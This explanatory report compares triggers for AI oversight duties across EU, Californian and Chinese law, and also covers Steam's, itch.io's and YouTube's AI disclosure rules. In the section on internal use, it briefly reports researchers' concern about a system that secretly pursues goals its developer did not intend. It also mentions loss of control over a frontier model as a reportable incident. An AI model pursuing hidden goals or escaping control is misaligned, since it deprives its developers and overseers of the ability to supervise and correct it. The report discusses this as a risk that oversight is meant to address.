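# Should AI oversight depend on who sees the outputs or on what the systems do?

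## What sets off a duty of AI oversight

Rules on artificial intelligence come from laws, online stores' terms for what they sell, and AI companies' contracts and public commitments. Almost all of these rules apply only under a stated condition. The European Union's AI Act, a wide-ranging law that entered into force in 2024, requires the maker of a chatbot to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but only where the system talks to people. A 2025 California law requires developers of very large AI models to publish information about a new model when they make it available to others, so a developer that keeps the model to itself does not have to publish this information.

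These rules reflect two ideas about when oversight should begin. One is that it should begin when people outside an organisation see the AI's output or get access to the model. The other is that it should depend on what the system can do, what its operators use it for or what has gone wrong, even if nobody outside sees any output. The difference matters most for AI that outsiders don't see, such as systems used inside the companies that build them.

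Lawmakers disagree more about what should set off a duty than about the duties themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for the most powerful models up to June 2026. It finds that all nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks, but that they differ on which developers, models and risks to cover.

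### Trigger, duty and enforcement

An AI oversight rule has three parts. The trigger is the condition that makes a duty apply, the duty is what somebody must then do, and enforcement is what happens if they don't. In Article 50(1) of the AI Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, the trigger is direct interaction between an AI system and a person. The duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that puts its name on the system, which must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

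A rule can fail in any of its three parts. A notice may reach the right person but do little for them, since someone who knows that a machine is advising them can still get bad advice. A duty can also fall on the wrong party. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only uses, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the developer whose model made them possible might face no consequences. Still, the trigger comes first, because the other two parts take effect only when it applies.

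### Five triggers

An audience trigger applies when people outside the organisation see, hear or interact with AI output. Article 50(1) is the standard example.

A release trigger applies when a developer makes a model or system available to someone outside its organization. California's SB 53 has one for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, and "deploy" means making it available to a third party.

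A capability trigger applies because of what a model can do. Regulators can measure that with tests or estimate it from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, explains that the AI Act by default treats a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

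A process trigger depends on how an organisation uses AI or what it permits the AI to do, regardless of who sees the result. Once the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems take effect, an employer that uses AI to help choose among job applicants will have to tell the applicants that it does.

An incident trigger applies when a defined event happens, and the duty is usually to report it. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone.

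Existing laws combine these conditions. SB 53 requires a release report only for models above 10^26 FLOP, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their risk assessments. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage mainly on company size, for example by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a condition determines which organisations a law covers, and lawmakers can combine it with any of the five triggers.

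### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer trains a language model large enough to cross the compute thresholds, and four groups use it for different purposes. A game studio licenses it to voice a character. An employer licenses it to rank job applicants. Months before either gets access, the developer's own engineers use it to write code for training the next model. Another company runs it as an agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, and gives it an email account and stored passwords.

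| Use | Audience | Release | Capability | Process | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices a game character | Yes, unless the AI is obvious to all players | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Only after an incident |
| Ranks job applicants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, under rules on hiring | Only after an incident |
| Writes training code inside its developer | No | No | Yes | Only under rules on internal use | Only after an incident |
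| Acts as an agent with email and passwords | When it writes to people outside | Yes | Yes | Yes, under rules on permissions | Only after an incident |

Capability is a property of the model, so every row has the same entry in the capability column. A rule based on capability alone therefore treats a model playing a shopkeeper the same as an agent with passwords.

The rules vary even for game characters, which seem the plainest case for an audience trigger. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt AI characters in a single-player game if it is clear that no other human can take part and obvious to every player, including vulnerable ones, that the character is AI. Lejman, a lawyer who advises games companies, points out in her note *Same NPC, different rules* that the same character may need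 a label in a more immersive or multiplayer game popular with children. She also mentions that a process rule, the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, can apply to games. The Commission's examples of such manipulation include characters built to steer players towards spending more.

The EU's audience rule does not cover the ranking system, for several reasons. The European Commission places "backend decision-support systems" outside Article 50(1) where the user sees the output but cannot interact with the system. If the recruiter can converse with it, an exception for obvious AI covers assistants that trained staff knowingly use for internal work such as human resources. A separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content does not apply either, because it excludes short sequences of numbers, such as a score. The process trigger does apply, though Lejman reports that most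 of the high-risk requirements have been postponed until December 2027.

No one outside the developer sees the training code, and source code is also exempt from the marking duty. SB 53's release report is not due because no third party has the model yet. The remaining triggers are the capability trigger, any process rule that expressly covers internal use (use of a model inside the organisation that developed it) and, if something goes badly wrong, the incident trigger.

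A rule that depends on who sees the outputs may cover only some steps of the agent's task. When the agent emails a supplier, it must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts, according to the European Commission. When it uses a stored password to log in to the supplier's ordering system and change an order, it may be exchanging data only with another machine. The rule does not cover backend calls between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a person, though changing the order could easily do more damage than sending the email. How the company obtained the agent can also matter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, may not cover an agent offered purely as a web service but would cover the same agent built into distributable software or connected hardware.

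### Seeing an output and being affected by it

An AI's output can hurt people who never see it. In the game, the people who see the output are also the people it can hurt. In hiring, the recruiter sees the score and loses nothing by it, while the rejected applicant may never learn that a score existed. A duty to inform whoever sees the output would therefore cover the recruiter but not the applicant.

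A duty towards affected people needs a different trigger, and EU law contains some, including the one behind the notice to job applicants. Another is in Article 50, among the audience rules. An organisation that uses AI to read people's emotions must tell the people exposed to it. The duty applies even if they see no output, as when a camera scores a shopper's face for mood, and even if the analysis runs later on a recording. This is a process trigger because it depends on what the organisation does to people.

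In the other two uses, the people who see the outputs differ even more from the people affected. The engineers see the training code, but a flaw in it could affect anyone who later relies on the next model, and nobody can identify those people while the code is being written. If the agent deletes a supplier's records, the supplier suffers a loss without having seen any AI output. Conversely, thousands of players can hear an AI shopkeeper's greeting without any of them being worse off.

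### How a trigger fails, and who can tell

A trigger can miss a harm because the rule's condition is never met, as with the applicant under a rule about audiences. It can also burden harmless uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk management plans for AI that makes decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, insurance, education and other services. On their reading, the bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed the paperwork to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to help draft the job description might also have counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan are arguing against rules of this type, and they acknowledge that judges could have rejected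 such results as absurd. But a company would have had to decide whether to use AI without knowing if judges would do so.

Audience rules have a similar drawback. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them. Labelling every harmless AI shopkeeper makes the label on an AI financial adviser a little less useful.

Widening a trigger usually means fewer missed harms but more burden. A badly chosen measure can both miss harms and add unnecessary burden. For instance, Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* raises the concern that a trigger based on training compute can cover a large climate model. Such a trigger can also leave out a small model with dangerous skills.

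It also matters in practice whether a regulator can observe that the trigger has been met. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* splits this question into three considerations.

- When does the fact become known? A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results exist only after the model does, and the effects on society only after deployment.
- How hard is it to measure, and do people agree on the method?
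- Can anyone outside the company check it?

The report cites New York as a warning on the last point. If companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, an outsider who finds no sign of compliance cannot tell whether a company broke the rule or judged itself exempt. California's legislators followed the report's advice and wrote all three considerations into SB 53, which requires a state department to weigh them each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

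This test gives very different results for the four uses. Anyone can buy the game and talk to the character. The employer knows that it ranks applicants by machine, but the applicants may not. Only the developer knows what its engineers do with an unreleased model, unless an employee speaks up. The agent's emails reach outsiders, but when it logs in with a valid password, the login can look like any other.

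If only the company can observe what triggers a duty, it may have a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to triggers based on dangerous properties of models, because a developer that tests for such a property and finds it takes on new duties that it could have avoided by not testing. The objection is strongest where the law leaves testing to the developer, since a developer cannot avoid the duty this way if an outside body runs the tests.

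### Why lawmakers choose each kind

Capability and process rules are meant to address dangers that may arise before a system has an audience, or without one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, possibly with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers get. They worry most about a system that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend while automating the developer's research. They concede that there was no public evidence on how closely companies check such systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a more ordinary example, a developer that uses an unreleased model to trade on the financial markets. The developer has no customers for the model and shows its output to nobody, but other traders bear some of the risk.

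The case for capability rules is that they can apply early and to few companies. Caputo (2025) describes the reasoning behind compute thresholds: regulators can track the resources used in training, predict roughly how capable the model will be, and keep the burden on large developers that can afford it. Process rules apply to the situations where people get hurt, whatever the technology, so they can cover a crude hiring tool that no capability test would identify.

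Incident rules suit a field where nobody can list the dangers in advance. A regulator can ask for reports of deaths, injuries or financial losses without predicting their cause, and most of the burden on companies comes after an incident. But these rules apply only once harm has occurred, and they depend on companies noticing and reporting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does not assume that companies will, since compliance has been low in some other fields even where reporting is compulsory.

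A release rule applies at the last point where the developer decides who can use the model, much as product law imposes duties when a product enters the market. It also lets researchers build and discard experimental models without filing a report on each.

The European Commission says the purpose of audience rules is to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and judge how far to trust what they read or hear. A text can deceive people only if they read it, so the audience is part of the harm of deception. Audience rules are also fairly easy to check from outside. A customer can find out whether a chatbot discloses that it is AI by starting a conversation, although an inspector may struggle to prove that a model wrote a particular paragraph.

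## Steam's rule on AI content that players see

Steam is an online store for PC games, owned by the US company Valve. Developers must fill in a questionnaire called the Content Survey before they can sell a game there. In January 2024 Valve added a section on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or code. The section first covered both AI used in making a game and AI content in the finished game. In January 2026 Valve narrowed it to what players see and hear, so the rule now depends mainly on what reaches the audience rather than on how the game was made. Most of the procedure stayed the same. Valve enforces the rule itself as part of its terms for developers, whereas public authorities enforce the labels that some laws require.

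### How the form works

In its 2024 wording, Valve's *Content Survey* documentation defined "pre-generated" content as anything developers made with the help of AI tools during development, and gave "art/code/sound/etc" as examples. Developers had to describe this use in detail. They also promised that the game contained nothing illegal or infringing, and Valve's reviewers checked AI material against that promise as they would any other content.

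"Live-generated" content is what an AI system produces while someone is playing, such as a shopkeeper's unscripted answers. Developers also had to explain how they would keep the AI from producing illegal content during play. Reviewers can't inspect this output before release as they can finished art, so Valve relies partly on players. They can report illegal AI output with a button in the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of the running game, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Valve refuses live-generated adult-only sexual content because it considers the legal and customer risks too high.

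Valve's reviewers compare the survey answers with the game and its store page before release. Steam then shows customers much of the AI disclosure on that page.

The 2026 form keeps the two types of content but changes what developers must disclose. The section now concerns AI used to create content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localization (translating and adapting a game for other languages). Valve states that "efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools are not the focus. The main yes-or-no question, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, also covers the store page, Steam community assets and marketing materials, so a studio that uses AI only for a promotional poster still has to disclose it.

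Developers make a separate disclosure about AI that generates content or code during play. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* reports that Valve now makes them responsible for guardrails against inappropriate as well as illegal content, and threatens to remove games without them from the store. Players will also be able to report material they think infringes copyright.

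### Five items under the old and new wording

| Item | 2024 form | 2026 form |
|---|---|---|
| Final art made with AI | Disclose | Disclose |
| Dialogue translated by AI | Disclose | Disclose |
| Code written with an AI assistant | Disclose | Apparently exempt |
| AI concept art that never ships | Probably disclose | Exempt, unless it appears in marketing |
| AI placeholder image left in by mistake | Disclose | Disclose |

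The coding assistant's exemption is the least certain. Code ships with a game, and Valve's list of examples ends in "etc.", so a strict reader could argue that AI-written code still counts. But players don't see or hear code, and the trade press reads the passage on efficiency gains as exempting it.

Concept art means the early sketches that a team uses to decide how a game should look. The 2024 section applied if a game "used AI services during development", which, read literally, includes sketches that the team later threw away. Under the 2026 wording, concept art matters only if the public sees it.

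A placeholder is a temporary image used until an artist makes the final one. If a studio forgets to replace an AI-generated placeholder, players see it and Valve's rule applies, because its wording has no exception for mistakes. But the studio fills in the survey before release, when it believes that all the placeholders are gone, so it will honestly answer no. Nobody will know that the rule applied unless a reviewer or a player recognises the image as AI-generated. Once Valve has approved the game, the studio has to contact Steam Support to correct its answer.

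### The Tomb Raider remake

In early June 2026, fans noticed an AI disclosure on the Steam page of *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*, a remake of the 1996 game. According to the disclosure, which Stevivor's *AI was used to create Tomb Raider Legacy of Atlantis* reproduces, the developers used AI for early exploration and temporary content, and people then "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. Crystal Dynamics, one of the two studios involved, responded to complaints by saying that all finished content was "human-crafted", but Kotaku's *Uh oh, GenAI was used in the development of the beautiful new* (2026) reports that some fans had lost all interest in the game.

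Nintendo Life's *Tomb Raider* (2026) gives the studio's explanation of its process. When a team is not sure an object is worth building for a level, it can use a generative tool to see how the object would look in place. If the result works, people design and build the real one.

Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) argues that, by this account, Crystal Dynamics didn't need to disclose anything, because the January rule covers only AI content in the final product or its marketing. That seems right if people replaced every AI asset, but it is less clear for the assets they "refined". An artist who repaints half of a generated texture leaves the other half in the game, and Valve has not published a threshold for how much human editing makes an asset human-made.

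A studio in that position can disclose and lose some customers, or stay silent and risk trouble with Valve. This puts studios that disclose in doubtful cases at a disadvantage to competitors that use the same workflow but interpret "human-crafted" more broadly.

### How many games disclose AI

One frequently quoted pair of figures is wrong. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules for how developers must disclose AI* reported in January 2026 that nearly 8,000 games released in the first six months of 2025 had disclosed generative AI, compared with around 1,000 in all of 2024. These numbers come from counts by Ichiro Lambe, a game developer who did the research for Totally Human Media, and his counts covered the whole Steam library, including older games. WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam* reports that 7,818 of about 114,126 games, or 7%,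 carried a disclosure on 13 July 2025, up from 1.1% in April 2024.

The same study found disclosures on about one in five games released in 2025. The 7,818 games with disclosures cannot all have come out that year, because Steam would then have released about 39,000 games in little more than six months. The study put the number of games added since April 2024 at just over 20,000.

The share has risen quickly since then. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which checks nearly every store page it can read, finds a disclosure on 20.1% of 2025 releases and 41.0% of 2026 releases so far. A community analysis puts the share at 49.9% for games released in October 2026, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). So the narrower wording did not stop the rise. All these counts depend on what developers choose to disclose, so they can't separate growth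 in AI use from greater willingness to disclose it. A game without a disclosure may also still contain AI content.

We Love It's *AI Disclosures* page sorts the disclosures of 18,364 released games by what developers used AI for. Nearly two thirds mention two-dimensional images and 17.0% mention localization. Only 2.2%, or 410 games, mention live generation, so the guardrail requirement applies to few games. Another 13.9% mention code and 5.2% mention brainstorming or prototyping, which the 2026 form doesn't seem to require developers to disclose. Some of these games predate the rewrite, but other developers may have disclosed more than they had to, as Tomb Raider's did.

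### What the label does for buyers

The label helps people who want to avoid AI art or at least know about it before paying. In summer 2026, the newsletter GameDiscoverCo asked about 3,800 committed Steam users how they felt about buying games with an AI disclosure. According to Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game*, 8% would never buy such a game, another 23.3% were not keen, and the rest were neutral or had no objection.

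WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games* reports that 10.9% of respondents in the same survey never read the disclosures and 44.7% only glanced at them. Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* reports that only 17% trusted developers to be open about AI-made visuals and sound. So a minority of buyers cares a good deal about the label, but many of them have little confidence that it is accurate.

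For unlawful live content, the label matters less than the duties that come with it, because the guardrails, the report button and the threat of removal affect what the AI does or how long the game stays on sale.

### Harms outside the rule

Valve acknowledges in its documentation that many artists are "rightfully concerned about exploitation and misuse", but its disclosure form does little about either concern. A studio that stops hiring concept artists and generates its sketches instead has nothing to disclose under the 2026 wording if the final art is human-made, although the artists have lost the work. Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI* (2026) lists the threat to creative jobs among the worries about generative AI, and suggests that copyright has driven disclosure rules more than openness towards players has. In a 2026 Game Developers Conference survey of more than 2,300 games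 professionals, 52% thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. Artists, designers, writers and programmers were the most critical, according to Hitmarker's *Over 50% of game developers say generative AI is harming the industry*.

The published wording of both forms also leaves out where training data came from. Developers are not required to name the works an image generator was trained on or to show that the artists agreed to their use. A studio that trains a generator on its own artists' drawings, with their consent and for extra pay, gets the same label as one that uses a generator trained on pictures copied from the web. The promise not to infringe copyright covers what is in the game, so it may not help an artist whose work was used for training but does not visibly reappear.

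Flaws in AI-written code can crash a game or expose account details, harming players who haven't "consumed" any AI content in Valve's sense. Disclosing such code on the label would help little, and testing the game would help more. Buyers can't judge the code's quality from a line about coding assistants, and bad code written by people is just as harmful.

### Should the label cover more, or disappear?

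One argument for the narrower rule is that AI features are now hard to avoid in ordinary software. PC Gamer lists cases that would be hard to classify under a broad rule, such as a marketing employee using ChatGPT to make a spreadsheet. If that counted, nearly every game would carry a label and buyers would learn nothing from it. Valve also has a better chance of checking the content of a finished game than the tools a programmer used to make it.

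Many people in the industry want the broader rule anyway. In a 2026 survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz, 88.4% of the 826 games workers who responded thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI, according to PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative*. GameDiscoverCo found that 55.7% of the Steam users it surveyed wanted a label where studios had used AI coding agents. Both groups probably follow the subject more closely than the average customer, but there is a lot of support among them for disclosing AI use that players can't see.

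Players argued about the same point in the comments under a report by GamingOnLinux (2026). One compared disclosure to the ingredients list on food, which people have a right to read for any reason. Another replied that the tools used to write code are not an ingredient of the game, unlike its artwork. That reply works for an assistant that explains an error message, but less well for one that writes a thousand lines of code that the studio ships.

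Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a competing store, wants the labels removed. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports his objections that the tag makes no sense because AI will be involved in nearly all future production, and that the tag makes success much harder for developers. The composer Joris de Man, however, thinks gamers have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance".

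Sweeney's objections conflict. A label can only hurt sales if buyers care about it and some competing games don't carry it, and in that case it still means something to them. He may be right later, but a yes-or-no label is most informative when about half of all products carry it, which is roughly where new Steam releases were in October 2026. Because Valve left out coding assistants, the label will probably take longer to become universal. Even then, the written descriptions could help a buyer distinguish AI-translated menus from an AI-written story.

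### itch.io and YouTube

The independent games store itch.io does include code in its disclosure rule. In *Generative AI Disclosure tagging*, its administrator leafo (2024) announced separate tags for AI-generated graphics, sound, text and code. Asked about ChatGPT, leafo answered that developers should tag a project if they insert code it generated, but need not if they only ask it a question. The rule therefore depends on what the project contains, whether or not players can see it. It would not cover concept art that never ships, so it also fails to address the loss of work for concept artists.

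itch.io made the answer compulsory for people who publish assets, such as packs of textures or sounds that other developers build into their games. They must tag AI-generated assets even if they modified them afterwards, which settles the question of "refined" content that Valve leaves open. Assets without the required tag lose their place in itch.io's browsing pages. This also helps with disclosure elsewhere, since a developer who buys a texture pack can't answer Valve's survey correctly without knowing how its maker produced it.

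YouTube exempts production help. According to its help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators need not disclose AI used for ideas, outlines, scripts, titles or thumbnails (the small pictures that advertise a video). Viewers see titles and thumbnails, so this exemption goes further than Valve's, which does not cover marketing images. YouTube mainly considers whether realistic content could mislead viewers about what happened. Creators must disclose a fake tornado approaching a real city but not a unicorn in a fantasy world, whereas a game developer would have to disclose AI art of either.

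YouTube also relies less on creators' honesty. It can add a label itself if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools, if the file carries C2PA metadata (a standard record of where a file came from) or if its systems detect AI content. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose risk having their videos removed or being suspended from the programme that pays them. The disclosure rule mostly covers realistic content, but creators must also disclose AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video.

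## Laws that require labels on AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, applies far more widely than Valve's terms, which bind only developers who sell on Steam. It gives some duties to providers and others to deployers, who use AI systems professionally.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What sets it off | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | The system interacts directly with people | Design it to tell them that it is AI |
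| 50(2) | Provider | The system generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | Add machine-readable marks and offer a way to detect them |
| 50(3) | Deployer | The system reads people's emotions, or sorts people by features such as their faces | Tell the people exposed to it |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The deployer uses AI to make a deepfake | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The deployer publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

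### Chatbots and emotion recognition

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies only when they deal with it "directly". If a customer service employee uses AI to draft an answer, reviews it properly and sends it, the European Commission treats the employee as the one talking to the customer, so no notice is required. A company isn't exempt merely because its staff could step in. Two customers may receive the same AI-written answer, one with a notice and one without, depending on whether an employee properly reviewed it first. A line in the terms of use doesn't count as a notice, because people easily miss it.

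The requirement to notify people about emotion recognition also applies to biometric categorisation, such as software that estimates visitors' ages from their faces. A gallery that uses such software can notify visitors with a sign at each entrance. Article 50 doesn't require the sign to explain why the gallery wants the information, although data protection law may. Visitors who object can stay away, but Article 50 doesn't give them a right to enter without being scanned.

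### Marks that attach to generation

The marking duty in Article 50(2) applies whether or not the output has an audience. The European Commission gives the example of someone who generates a deepfake for a personal Christmas card. That person doesn't have to label it, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use by deployers, but the provider of the image generator must still mark the file.

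A mark can be a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or metadata stored in the file. Providers can also keep logs or "fingerprints" of what their systems produce and compare a suspect file with them. Whatever the method, providers must give people a way to use it to check content. The marks must work across companies' systems and survive both ordinary changes, such as compression, and deliberate attempts to remove them. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible.

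Standard editing is exempt. The Commission interprets this to mean that providers don't have to mark AI translations or grammar corrections but do have to mark AI summaries, because summarising changes the substance of the text.

The Commission's guidelines also reintroduce some conditions based on who sees the output. A provider can leave business output unmarked if it is strictly technical, only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will see it, and safeguards keep it from leaving those organisations. In film, advertising and game production, only the final output needs a mark, which resembles Valve's treatment of concept art.

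The Commission reasons that the marks exist to help people tell AI content from other content, so they add little where no outsider will see the content. That makes sense for preventing deception, but it means that even the duty that applies when content is generated leaves no reliable trace of AI use inside companies. A factory's AI-written maintenance instructions could contain a dangerous error and reach the technicians unmarked.

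### Deepfakes

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Content can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive. The European Commission reads "existing" to include a realistic person who could exist, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

The audience matters because the deployer has to consider who will foreseeably see the content. Content can count as a deepfake just because children or elderly people in that audience are likely to take it for real. A company that puts a video in its staff newsletter need not consider what would happen if the video spread to the general public. But the duty to label can still apply inside a company. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating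 employees on the year's results.

Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools by the time they first encounter the content, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can use a less intrusive disclosure. A deployer who makes a deepfake but never shows it to anyone has no viewer to inform, so in practice the duty depends on what people see.

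The exemption for personal use leaves a large gap because it covers individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A platform that only hosts a deepfake is not a deployer either. So when a private person makes a fake video that thousands of people share, Article 50 may require only the provider's machine-readable mark, which viewers can't see unless someone checks for it. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve these marks and make them visible. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

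### Text that informs the public

The duty to label AI-written text applies only to published text. According to the European Commission, a text counts as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. An article on a company's internal network doesn't count, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. The text must also inform the public about something of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety, so an AI-written fantasy novel needs no label.

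The two labelling duties in Article 50(4) treat older material differently. A deepfake made before 2 August 2026 does not need a label added afterwards. Text that AI wrote before that date does need one if its deployer publishes it on or after that date, because publication triggers the duty for text.

A publisher can leave out the label if it meets two conditions:

- A person with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it has exercised that control. This must include checking the facts. A spell check or a quick approval is not enough, and if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.
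- A person or organisation holds legal responsibility for the publication, and readers can easily find out who that is and how to contact them.

An AI-written sustainability report can qualify if a company's compliance staff review it properly, but a self-published AI book on climate change can't qualify if nobody has checked it.

Under the exemption, readers get someone to hold responsible for a text instead of information about how it was made. That is a reasonable trade for a newspaper, whose readers mostly care whether an article is accurate. But a missing label can mean that a journalist wrote the article, that an editor checked an AI draft, or that the publisher broke the rule, and the only way to find out which is through the publisher's records or staff.

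### The 2026 amendment and the code of practice

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the wording of these labelling duties unchanged. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That period has now ended. It also rewrote Article 50(7), under which the Commission must assess whether following a code of practice is enough to meet the duties on marking, deepfakes and text, and may set common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

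So far it has not needed to. Independent experts drew up a code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that assessment the next day (Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

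The code is voluntary and has one section for providers and another for deployers. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the provider section. According to the European Commission, Lufthansa, Getty Images and Lenovo signed the deployer section, and about half of all signatories are small or recently founded companies.

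If a company signs the code, authorities will focus on whether it does what the code says, and they can treat its efforts as a reason for a lower fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that such a company may face more requests for information. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law.

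### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, limits its coverage more sharply by audience. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, with details such as the provider's name and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool for detecting that content and let users add a visible label. The statute doesn't require any of this for text.

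The threshold exempts small developers and makes the law easier to apply to well-known products. But a system's popularity is a poor guide to how harmful a particular image is. SB 942 imposes no duty on a service with 50,000 users that specialises in fake nudes, or on a company whose image generator is available only to its own staff.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The amendment also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard provenance data (data about a file's origin) and show users what it reveals. Sites that offer generative systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that lack the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let buyers add provenance data to genuine recordings.

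Whether China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply depends on who gets the service, regardless of the service's size. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank can therefore give its staff an in-house model without taking on duties under the measures, though other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

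China's separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, add detail but do not remove that limit. Services must put visible labels on certain content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. California will introduce this duty for platforms in 2027, while Article 50 only encourages it.

### How often labels appear

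Available measurements suggest that voluntary labelling worked badly. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of 50 widely used image generators.

Even content with a mark may lose it or go unlabelled once somebody uploads it. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that its staff had put 516 AI-made posts on several large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. The same month, Washington Post reporters uploaded one fake video, made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying standard provenance data, to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

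These tests predate the legal duties in the EU and California, so they don't measure compliance with either law. They also cover different steps, marking by generators and labeling by platforms. Article 50(2) should raise the share of generators that add marks, but it doesn't require platforms to read or display them. If the 30% figure has stayed about the same, many viewers will still see no label even when the provider complies fully with the Act.

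### Sexual deepfakes

Labels are least useful for realistic sexual images of real people. If someone makes a fake nude of a colleague, labeling it "AI-generated" does almost nothing to help her, because the harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Some of the harm may occur even if only the person who made the image ever sees it.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 applies mainly to publication. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, including a "digital forgery" made with AI. For an image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. Threatening to publish can also be a crime, so the Act covers some blackmail before anyone else sees the image. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove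 such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it on a phone does not commit the publication offence. The removal procedure doesn't help the person depicted either, since there is nothing online to remove.

Since February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create or request a fake intimate image of an adult who doesn't consent, unless the accused reasonably believes that the person does. Prosecutors don't have to prove a sexual motive, a wish to cause distress or any plan to share the image. Sharing such images was already an offence. A request can be a crime even if nobody fulfils it. Reasonable excuse is a defence.

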